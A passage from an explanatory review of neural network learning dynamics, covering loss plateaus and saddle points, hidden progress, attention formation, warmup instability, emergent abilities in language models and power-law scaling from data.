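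Less is known about what happens after the first plateau. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. When the initial weights are small, the saddle at zero dominates early training. Along the best escape route, one direction increasingly outweighs the others in the deeper layers, and in layer 16 it is at least twice as strong as any other. This result covers only the first escape. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training remains an open problem.

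### Two causes within the saddle account

Even networks that both move from saddle to saddle can do so for different reasons. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found such learning in linear, ReLU and convolutional networks and in linear self-attention. Self-attention is how a transformer combines information from different positions in its input, and the linear version omits the softmax. Each network first behaves like a smaller network with one unit, then like one with two, and so on. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, which is one of several attention operations that run in parallel.

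In a two-layer linear network, the data cause the plateaus. Weights grow exponentially along every direction that links inputs to outputs, fastest where that link is strongest. All the neurons line up with the strongest direction first, which makes them act as a single neuron.

In linear self-attention, the pauses come from the initial weights. The output of each head depends on the product of several of its own weights, so a head that starts slightly ahead increases its lead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is at 0.038. Under exponential growth, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

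This difference can be tested. Adding neurons to a linear network should hardly change its plateaus, but adding heads to self-attention should shorten its plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the input-output links equally strong should remove every plateau after the first in the linear network, but only shorten those in self-attention. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed all four predictions. Someone who saw only the loss curves and knew that both networks were passing near saddles would not know whether to change the data or the number of units to shorten the plateaus.

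Zhang and colleagues also identify cases where the account fails. A network with large random initial weights usually starts too far from any of the simpler solutions, so its loss falls smoothly. A two-layer tanh network behaves like a linear network at first, because tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero. But once its weights grow, nothing keeps it near the one-neuron solution, so it probably does not go from saddle to saddle in general.

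Saddle-to-saddle learning does not strictly require small initial weights, either. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights that all lay close to a few directions. Its loss dropped at once, then went through plateaus. So the lack of an initial plateau does not rule out saddle-to-saddle learning.

### Hidden progress in learning parities

A long flat stretch in the loss followed by a sudden drop could also mean that the network searches at random until it happens to find the solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) investigated this possibility using sparse parities. The input is a string of n random bits, and the right answer is whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to work out which k bits matter. Knowing only some of them does not help, because odd and even remain equally likely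 until all k are known. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits.

Barak and colleagues found that several kinds of network learned such parities with standard training. The loss and the error stayed near chance, then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. A random search through the possible sets would take about as long, so neither the shape of the curve nor the growth in the plateau's length distinguishes the two explanations.

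The spread of the learning times is more informative, because a random search has no memory and some runs should therefore succeed very early. If the chance of success were one in 10,000 at each step, about 10 per cent of runs would finish within the first 1,000 steps. Barak and colleagues did not see these early finishes, and found that the time a network needed depended on its initial weights. They also found that the weights moved further from their starting values during the plateau, so the network was making steady progress that did not show in the loss.

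For a simple network that multiplies k weighted sums of the bits, they proved that the error stays close to one half for almost all the time before the network reaches perfect accuracy. The reason is much the same as in the two-weight model. Each relevant weight w grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other relevant weights, so if they are all equal, dw/dt = w^(k−1). If k = 4 and the weights must grow from 1 to 10 before the network answers reliably, that growth takes 0.495 units of time. Halfway through that time, the weights have reached only 1.41, and their product, which sets the strength of the correct signal, is 0.04 per cent of its final value.

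Hidden progress therefore competes with random search as an explanation, but it is compatible with saddle points. The two-weight model also makes progress that barely affects the loss, so finding a quantity that rises during a plateau does not show which mechanism is at work. The mechanisms differ in the information that drives the growth. In Rawal and DeWeese's theory, it is the correlation between the target and individual inputs, which their formula requires to be above zero. In a parity of two or more random bits, this correlation is zero because no single bit helps predict the answer. The network has to amplify a much weaker pattern that involves several bits at once, so the formula cannot predict a parity network's plateau, although the feedback between weights is similar.

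This shared feedback can still be useful for prediction. Nam and colleagues describe earlier work on a task that mixes several parities, some much more common than others. They modelled each parity with its own pair of weights, as in the two-weight model, and set the constants using only the first parity that a two-layer ReLU network learned. The resulting sigmoids closely followed the network's progress on the others. The toy model can explain the timing of the drops but not how the network found the relevant bits, because the toy model had the right parities built in.

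### Slow attention in small transformers

Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers. Every training step used a fresh batch of 256 examples, so the plateau was not a case of grokking. During the plateau, the network could copy the first number correctly, which is the easiest part of the task, but it tended to repeat one answer in the remaining positions. About 80 per cent of its outputs matched the output after them.

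Its internal representations had also collapsed. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position. Gopalani and Hu compared the hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity between output positions rose to about 0.95 early in training, so the network was treating different positions almost alike.

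To get each answer right, the network has to attend to the two numbers it must add. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and that much of the rise came before the loss dropped. This is another case of hidden progress, but here it occurred in an identifiable part of the network, which made it possible to intervene.

In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant throughout training. With a constant of 10, the network learned sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6. With constants of 0.5 and 0.2, the plateau and the collapse lasted much longer. In another experiment, they took the attention weights and the embeddings (which turn each token into a list of numbers) from a trained network, kept them fixed, and trained everything else from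 scratch. The plateau largely disappeared. It remained when they instead used the trained embeddings and output layer, or the trained feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

That comparison is the best evidence for this account, because it shows that a head start helps only if it includes attention. The scaling experiment is harder to interpret on its own, because multiplying attention by 10 also strengthens the signal that reaches the later layers, which might be part of the reason learning speeds up.

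Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to form, but saddle points could explain it. An attention score is a product of two sets of weights, the keys and queries, and is multiplied by further weights before it reaches the output. If these all start small, they should slow one another's growth, as a and b do. Supplying the finished attention weights would then remove the plateau because the network would start beyond the saddle. Gopalani and Hu note that existing saddle-to-saddle theories of transformers assume extremely small initial weights and a simplified form of attention. They repeated their experiment with different numbers of layers and heads, different widths and another optimiser, but did not report varying the initial scale of the attention weights. Varying it would show whether smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau, as the saddle account predicts.

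The softmax is less likely to be the root cause. It can make gradients vanish, but the loss still plateaued in the main experiments, which used linear attention and so had no softmax. The plateau was longer with softmax attention.

### Plateaus caused by large steps

A plateau can also occur in a network that would learn quickly with smaller steps. Language model training normally begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero to its peak. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, cut the warmup to 16 steps in models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. They tried five peak learning rates, from about 0.0005 to 0.008. In every case the loss fell rapidly, then plateaued near the end of the warmup. Higher learning rates also produced higher spikes in the loss.

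The explanation involves sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. For a single weight θ with loss λθ²/2, the sharpness is λ, and one step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ = 100 and η = 0.019, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so θ alternates in sign but approaches zero. If η = 0.021, each step multiplies θ by −1.1, so it moves further from zero. Training is stable only when η is below 2/λ. Zhou and colleagues show that as the learning rate approaches this limit, the guaranteed improvement per step shrinks to zero.

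They then found that the models' sharpness was very high just after the first update and soon fell steeply. A short warmup therefore brings the learning rate to its peak while the limit is still low. The same learning rate is safe later, which explains why the trouble occurs only near the start. If this explanation is right, a higher peak should also need a longer warmup. For peaks between about 0.0005 and 0.004, the warmup that gave the best final loss did grow in proportion to the peak, but this relationship did not hold at 0.008.

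This evidence comes directly from language models, so it does not have to be extrapolated from a toy model. The evidence linking sharpness to the plateau is weaker. The model can still improve when the guaranteed improvement is zero. The formula also applies to sharpness adjusted for the optimiser, which gives each weight its own step size, but the measured values leave out that adjustment. The experiment shows convincingly that a short warmup leads to plateaus, but less convincingly that the stability limit explains how long they last.

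### What would separate the accounts

The accounts predict different results when a researcher changes the initial weights, the warmup or the attention:

| Account | Smaller initial weights | Longer warmup | Finished attention weights supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle point | Longer plateau | More steps on the plateau, because early steps are smaller | Shorter plateau if attention weights were among the small ones |
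| Hidden progress on parities | Longer plateau | More steps on the plateau | Shorter plateau in a transformer, if attention picks out the relevant bits |
| Slow attention | No clear prediction | More steps on the plateau | Little or no plateau |
| Instability | Depends on how the change affects sharpness | Shorter plateau or none | No clear prediction |

Most of these entries are inferences from the equations, but a few come from experiments. Rawal and DeWeese tested the effect of initial weights in networks without attention, Zhou and colleagues varied the warmup, and Gopalani and Hu supplied the model's attention pattern.

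The easiest test is to change the learning rate, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. In the two-weight model, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps on the plateau, from 460 to 920 in the earlier example. If instability causes the plateau, halving the learning rate should shorten or remove it. This test distinguishes instability from the other explanations, but it cannot distinguish those from one another, because they all involve slow growth that larger steps would speed up.

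Supplying fully trained attention weights does not distinguish slow attention learning from a saddle point either. The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels of detail, since a saddle point could be the reason attention learns slowly.

### Language models slow down without a plateau

With an ordinary warmup, a language model's loss falls quickly from the start of pretraining, then more slowly, with no sudden drop later. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call this slowdown loss deceleration. They found it in models they trained with 14 million to 472 million parameters, and in the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve is a steep, nearly straight line followed by a shallower one.

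After the change of slope, the loss at step T is approximately

L(T) = L_d × (t_d/T)^r,

where t_d is the step at which the lines meet, L_d is the loss there and r is the slope of the shallow line. For the smallest model, the lines meet at step 5,900 with a loss of 4.05, and r is 0.013, so doubling the length of training lowers the loss by only about 0.9 per cent. For the largest, they meet at step 4,600 with a loss of 2.64, and r is 0.053, so doubling lowers the loss by about 3.6 per cent. Larger models still slow down, but they do so at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards.

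Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which improving the predictions for some tokens makes others worse. They measure the cancellation with

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the sizes of the changes.

If the loss on one token falls by 0.5 and the loss on another rises by 0.4, the net gain is only 0.1 out of a total movement of 0.9, and D is 0.89. The average improvement per token equals the average size of the changes multiplied by 1 − D. During deceleration, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which cut the improvement by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cut the improvement by a factor of 10, so cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown.

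In the plateau of the two-weight model, by contrast, every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so D is zero, and learning is slow because each push is tiny. In the language models, the individual changes remained fairly large and mostly cancelled out. This difference counts against the idea that deceleration is an escape from a saddle at zero, but not against every toy model. In parity learning, for example, the pushes from different examples also largely cancel until the network has found the relevant bits.

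Instability does not explain the slowdown either. Mircea and colleagues found that sharpness along the update direction peaked and began to fall before the slowdown, which fits the early fall in sharpness that Zhou and colleagues observed. The models therefore slowed down while the loss landscape was becoming easier to optimize.

Zero-sum learning describes well how the slowdown happens, but it doesn't explain why the examples come into conflict. Some conflict is inevitable for any model that approaches the best it can do. If half the examples have a target of 1, the other half have a target of −1 and the model cannot tell them apart, its best prediction is 0, and moving away from 0 in either direction helps one half and hurts the other. A small language model might reach such a compromise because it has too few parameters to treat different contexts differently. Mircea and colleagues suggest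 that reducing the conflict directly might improve models without making them larger. Reducing it would also test whether the conflict causes the slowdown.

Instability is the plateau explanation that applies most directly to language models, but only when the warmup is too short. The evidence for slow attention is partial. Gopalani and Hu examined early versions of the Pythia language models, the largest of which has 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the similarity between hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The models' output was also repetitive, as the small transformer's had been. Both symptoms accompanied the plateau in the addition task, but Gopalani and Hu did not alter the attention of the large models, so the symptoms could have another cause there.

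The saddle account could still hold for particular abilities within a language model. If the model learns many things, each after its own delay, averaging the loss over tokens could hide the separate drops, just as group averages hid the jumps in individual people's practice curves. A smooth total loss is therefore weak evidence against saddles. To test this, researchers would have to track the loss on narrow groups of tokens, look for separate plateaus, and check whether these lengthen when the initial weights are smaller.

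## Emergent abilities: scoring thresholds, random seeds and real jumps

A benchmark tests one narrow ability, so its score can jump while a language model's total loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. Their definition describes a pattern across models without specifying its cause.

Early guesses about why a model failed a task could be wrong. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. The size at which an ability appears also depends on the family of models. Wei and colleagues list 14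 tasks on which a PaLM with only 62 billion parameters beat chance, although GPT-3 and a LaMDA with 137 billion parameters did not. They suggest that PaLM had better training data, or gained from splitting numbers into single digits.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, its task accuracy is q^20:

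| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while task accuracy rises about 70-fold. A small test exaggerates the contrast. At 0.7 per token, task accuracy is 0.0008, so a model would probably get none of 100 questions right, and researchers might conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

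In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) combined this arithmetic with power-law scaling. Suppose the loss per token, ℓ, falls as a power of model size. The probability of one right token is e^(−ℓ), so the probability of L right tokens in a row is e^(−Lℓ). With L = 20, halving ℓ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises task accuracy from 0.02 to 0.14, and halving it again raises accuracy to 0.37. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since only the most probable option counts.

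They tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. These results support the explanation better than a matching curve would, but only four sizes of GPT-3 were available, which is few for judging whether a curve is smooth.

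Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, the abilities appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics.

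Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by average error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a cutoff. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they were scored only on whether they got a whole set right.

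Showing that a score can create a jump does not show that it created each reported jump. The photograph experiment has this weakness, as does a toy model that reproduces a large network's curve. The arithmetic experiment is stronger because it re-scored the outputs of the models that had shown the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and claim only that some reported cases appear to be mirages.

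They also assume in their formula that every token has the same chance of error, which they acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 60 per cent of tokens right on the rest. Its average token accuracy is 0.8, but its task accuracy is about 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the table. Predicting task accuracy therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which depends on what the model has learned. The scoring account does not explain how the model's token accuracy improves.

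### A threshold in pretraining loss

On some tasks, performance stays flat at first even when the score is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested saved versions of each on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Those four were two sets of exam questions, including the English test MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

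When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes followed the same curve. Another 28 smaller models, trained on different amounts of text, largely followed it too. This explains why an ability can seem to require a large model. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, and loss follows L = E + A/N^a, where N is the number of parameters, E = 1.8 and a = 0.1. If a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 2.3, reaching 2.2 means cutting the reducible loss (L - E) from 0.5 to 0.4, which takes 1.25^10, or about 9.3, billion parameters. A researcher who compares models trained on the same amount of text would see the ability appear at that size, but a smaller model trained for longer might reach the same loss.

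On the exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the models assigned to the right option. That probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, which the scoring account does not predict.

The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved before the loss crossed the threshold, but this didn't mean the model had become better at identifying the right answers. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that puts 0.7 on a random option and 0.1 on each of the other three averages 1.02. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, it scores 0.75 but is still no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss crossed the threshold.

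The same problem might affect some of Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence. They showed that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, but a smooth curve on that score could combine an early gain from more cautious guessing with a later gain from knowing the answers. Checking the probability LaMDA assigned to the right option on those tasks would separate the two.

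The loss threshold of 2.2 marks where a model can suddenly begin to solve word problems, but it does not explain why. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the figure would change with a different tokeniser or set of training texts. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss but different architectures performed differently after fine-tuning, so loss does not capture everything that affects performance. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends there. The bend is enough to make extrapolation from weaker models fail, but it does not require an abrupt change inside the network.

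### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most graphs of emergent abilities show a single training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens after training the same model many times with different random seeds. Repeating the training of large models is too expensive, so they trained small transformers, with 250 seeds per size for a counting task and 200 for an addition task.

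In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Models trained on sequences of length up to 30 and were tested on sequences of length 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested on length 40. They wrote the sum backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit. Both tests therefore measured whether a model had learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it was trained on.

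At many model sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As the addition models grew, the most common result, or mode, jumped from failure to success. Average accuracy rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew. Among runs above 20 per cent accuracy, average performance also improved gradually.

An example shows how this produces jumps in ordinary graphs. Suppose four model sizes have success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and that a success scores 100 per cent and a failure zero. Over many runs, the average score rises in equal steps, while the most common score jumps from zero to 100 per cent between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which may come after any of the first three sizes, and a 39 per cent chance of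 seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a single run would usually suggest. No addition model succeeded at the smallest sizes. The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one series of models and at a width of two attention heads in another, while most runs still failed. In the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but never handled longer sequences, however wide the models were. So learning the procedure required a minimum capacity, and above it, chance partly determined which runs learned it.

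Random variation in whether a run succeeded also explained why the four-layer models' average accuracy at counting fell before rising again as the models became wider. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Someone who saw only the average could have concluded that wider models count less well.

Exact matching could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. They took the largest loss on any single token in each sequence and averaged it over sequences. Addition runs still formed clusters, while in counting the failed runs were more spread out. This reduces the worry that the scoring created the clusters but doesn't remove it, because a continuous score can still change sharply. Taking the worst token in each sequence gives a rare error far more weight than averaging over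 tokens would.

The existence of two clusters also does not explain why a run lands in one rather than the other. Some starting weights might lead to a different solution, or they might only make learning slower. Grokking experiments have shown that runs can look like permanent failures because training stopped too soon. Training the failed addition models well beyond their 30,000 steps would help distinguish these possibilities.

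### Relearning multiple choice in Qwen2.5

To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They then continued training each whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For the smaller model, they repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights per mixture.

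When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another reached at least 25 per cent, the score from random guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around or above chance. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent MMLU questions. At lower shares, its scores formed two clusters across the 20 runs Zhao and colleagues used per mixture.

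The runs still formed clusters when measured with a continuous loss. At the 10 per cent mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). This is better evidence against a scoring artefact than the addition result, because it does not depend on picking out the worst token. Losses on the training text formed a single cluster, so the runs did not divide into generally good and generally bad models.

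Zhao and colleagues randomised only parts of the models, which seriously limits the experiment. The other layers kept what they had learned in pretraining, so these were not 80 independent attempts to acquire the ability. The results show that relearning it can succeed or fail by chance. Outcomes could vary more in full pretraining, since every layer would start from random weights, or less, since the model would see far more text. The smaller model also trained for two passes through the data and the larger one for five, so size may not account for all of the difference in their results.

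A third experiment shows that the average can jump too. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, using either the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb. The training questions fitted both rules, but some of the other sentences favoured the correct one. When these made up 10 per cent of the other sentences, average accuracy on new test questions jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. The 80 runs again split between the two rules. Success that varies randomly between runs can therefore produce a smooth average and a jumping mode, but does not always do so.

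### Skills learned in order

Another account predicts that abilities appear one after another, starting with those that get the most training. Nam and colleagues describe one version, a model of mixed parities that some of them first developed in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). Each parity counts as a separate skill, and a power law determines how often each appears in the data.

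Every skill in this model grows along the sigmoid curve that also produces loss plateaus, and the time a skill takes to reach half strength is inversely proportional to its frequency. If three skills appear in 40, 10 and 2.5 per cent of examples, and each starts at one ten-thousandth of full strength, they reach half strength at times of about 12, 46 and 184. When the second skill reaches half strength, the third is at only 0.1 per cent of full strength.

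The model closely matched a two-layer ReLU network over training time and as Nam and colleagues varied the amount of data and the number of parameters. On this account, larger networks learn more skills because limited resources go to the most common skills first. The strength of a skill is a continuous measure of how closely the network's output follows the correct parity, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the rises in strength.

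In the example above, starting a skill at a tenth of the strength delays it by only about 25 per cent. Under the model, different seeds should therefore shift the timing somewhat but leave the order of widely separated skills unchanged. Runs could form two clusters if training stopped just as a skill was taking off, but the clusters should merge with more training.

Language models seem to acquire many skills in a stable order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found similar orders in several families of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models trained on different data. It attributes the order to complex skills building on simpler ones. The order could also arise because models learn common skills first, if the same skills are common in every large collection of text. To test between these explanations, researchers could make a complex skill much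 more common in the training data and see whether it still appears after the simpler skills it depends on.

### Abrupt changes in continuous measures

The best-known abrupt change during training concerns in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a passage to predict what comes next. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues measured how far loss falls between early and late tokens in a passage, using 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A drop of 0.4 means the right token becomes about 1.5 times as probable.

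The rise coincided with the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models cannot form them, and these models showed no such rise. This makes induction heads a more convincing explanation than the timing alone would.

The benefit ended at about the same level in models of different sizes, so a graph of the finished models with two or more layers would have shown no jump with scale. Abrupt learning during training and an abrupt difference between finished models are separate phenomena, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

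*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports both. The probability of the correct token rose sharply during training and between model sizes, so the jumps did not come from an all-or-nothing score. In pretrained language models, patching a small set of attention heads (replacing part of their internal workings with values from elsewhere) produced abilities before they would have arisen naturally.

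That intervention suggests that much of what those abilities required was already in place and that the missing part was in the attention heads. This agrees with Gopalani and Hu's addition experiments, where supplying finished attention weights largely removed the plateau. It could also explain why success varies randomly between runs, if the right attention pattern develops sooner in some runs than in others.

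*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an ability can appear suddenly while its internal mechanism develops gradually, as in the hidden progress behind some loss plateaus. Finding gradual internal change therefore does not show that a jump was an artefact of scoring. If it was, the probability of the right answer should also have been rising gradually, whereas hidden progress can leave that probability flat for a long time.

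Some evidence of real transitions is much weaker. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare. They report a transition in its use of words that did not appear in its loss. But one of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words, which requires every character in a word to be correct, and such all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. They also studied only one small model.

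### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about a change of score, repeated training and measurements inside the network. Some of these entries are inferences that nobody has tested in large models:

| Account | Continuous score | Many random seeds | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring threshold | The jump becomes gradual | One cluster | The right answer's probability and the parts behind it improve gradually |
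| Random success | Two clusters remain | The share of successes changes with scale | Successful runs contain a procedure that failed runs lack |
| Skills learned by frequency | A steep rise remains | Similar order, with modest differences in timing | Each skill grows from a small start, the commonest first |
| Loss threshold | The flat stretch remains | Runs with equal loss score alike | No specific prediction |
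| Attention patterns | The jump remains | Timing varies between runs | The right attention pattern forms as the ability appears, and supplying it early brings the ability forward |

The Qwen2.5 results are a problem for the loss-threshold account. The runs' training losses formed one smooth cluster, but their MMLU scores formed two, so runs with similar losses may have had quite different abilities. However, the cluster of losses could have straddled a threshold. Plotting each run's MMLU score against its loss would settle this.

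The stable order of skills and the random success of individual runs are easier to reconcile. A model might learn both simple and complex addition late in one run and early in another, but learn simple addition first each time.

### More than one cause for one ability

Several of these mechanisms can contribute to the same jump. Suppose that 40 per cent of runs learn the right procedure for a task with 20-token answers and get 99 per cent of tokens right, while the other runs get 80 per cent right. Under exact matching, the two groups score 0.82 and 0.01, a gap of 0.81. Scoring by token shrinks the gap to 0.19 but still leaves two distinct groups, so exact matching has magnified a real difference. A researcher who saw the gap shrink might wrongly conclude that scoring had caused all of it.

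Different causes can also act at different points on the same curve. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the gap between the clusters on MMLU came mainly from whether a model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which raised its score from near zero to 25 per cent. Du and colleagues' models started at 25 per cent and had to learn to choose the right option. These models improved steadily on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, while their MMLU scores stayed flat, so format is unlikely to explain the threshold on MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because its questions require broader knowledge.

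*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Wei and colleagues also found differences between subjects within MMLU, with the most emergence in the social sciences and humanities. All the subjects share one format, so learning the format cannot explain that difference. To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers could do many training runs and record, for each subject, the share of valid answers and the probability of the right option when the answer is valid.

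## Power-law scaling inherited from the data

Text contains many power laws, the best known being Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In one family of accounts, a network's loss follows a power law because its data has a regularity like this. One such account is the model of mixed parities, in which networks learn skills in order of frequency. In others, the power law comes from the patterns of variation in the inputs, the number of dimensions the inputs occupy, or how quickly the link between words weakens with distance.

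### Rare skills and the remaining loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta and which one can think of as skills. The network either has a skill or lacks it. Number the skills from commonest to rarest, and let the share of predictions that need skill k be proportional to k^−(a+1), with a above zero. Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever a prediction needs it. Once the network has learned the n commonest skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

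Σ_(k>n) k^−(a+1) ≈ ∫ k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a,

with the integral running from n to infinity.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−a. Adding data reduces the loss more slowly than adding parameters, because rare skills appear in few examples. Suppose the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. In D examples, skill k appears a number of times proportional to D × k^−(a+1). Setting this equal to the fixed number gives the rarest skill the network can learn, so n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). The reducible loss therefore falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

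If a = 0.5, halving the reducible loss requires four times as many skills, since 4^−0.5 = 0.5, and so four times as many parameters. But the rarest of those skills is one-eighth as common as the previous rarest, since 4^1.5 = 8, so the network needs eight times as much data. The scaling exponent is therefore 0.5 for parameters and 1/3 for data.

Michaud and colleagues tested the derivation on a mixture of 500 parities with a = 0.4. Small networks failed completely on many parities, and networks learned each parity only above a rough threshold of network size or amount of data. The average loss fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these jumps. The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the theory gives the same exponent as for data, 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare parities took less time to learn than expected, because learning time was proportional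 to frequency^−0.81 instead of frequency^−1. Putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35.

The length of the list may explain some of the remaining gap. With an endless list of skills and a = 0.4, going from 10 learned skills to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of 2.5. With a list of 500 skills, the same progress cuts it by a factor of about 4, because less remains to be learned. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that with a finite list the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential fall. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps but predicts the exponent for parameters well.

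### Looking for the skills in language models

Michaud and colleagues found that loss in the Pythia language models fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequency of the kth most common skill should fall as k^−1.083. To estimate these frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their loss gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared skill. The size of the kth largest group fell roughly as k^−1.24.

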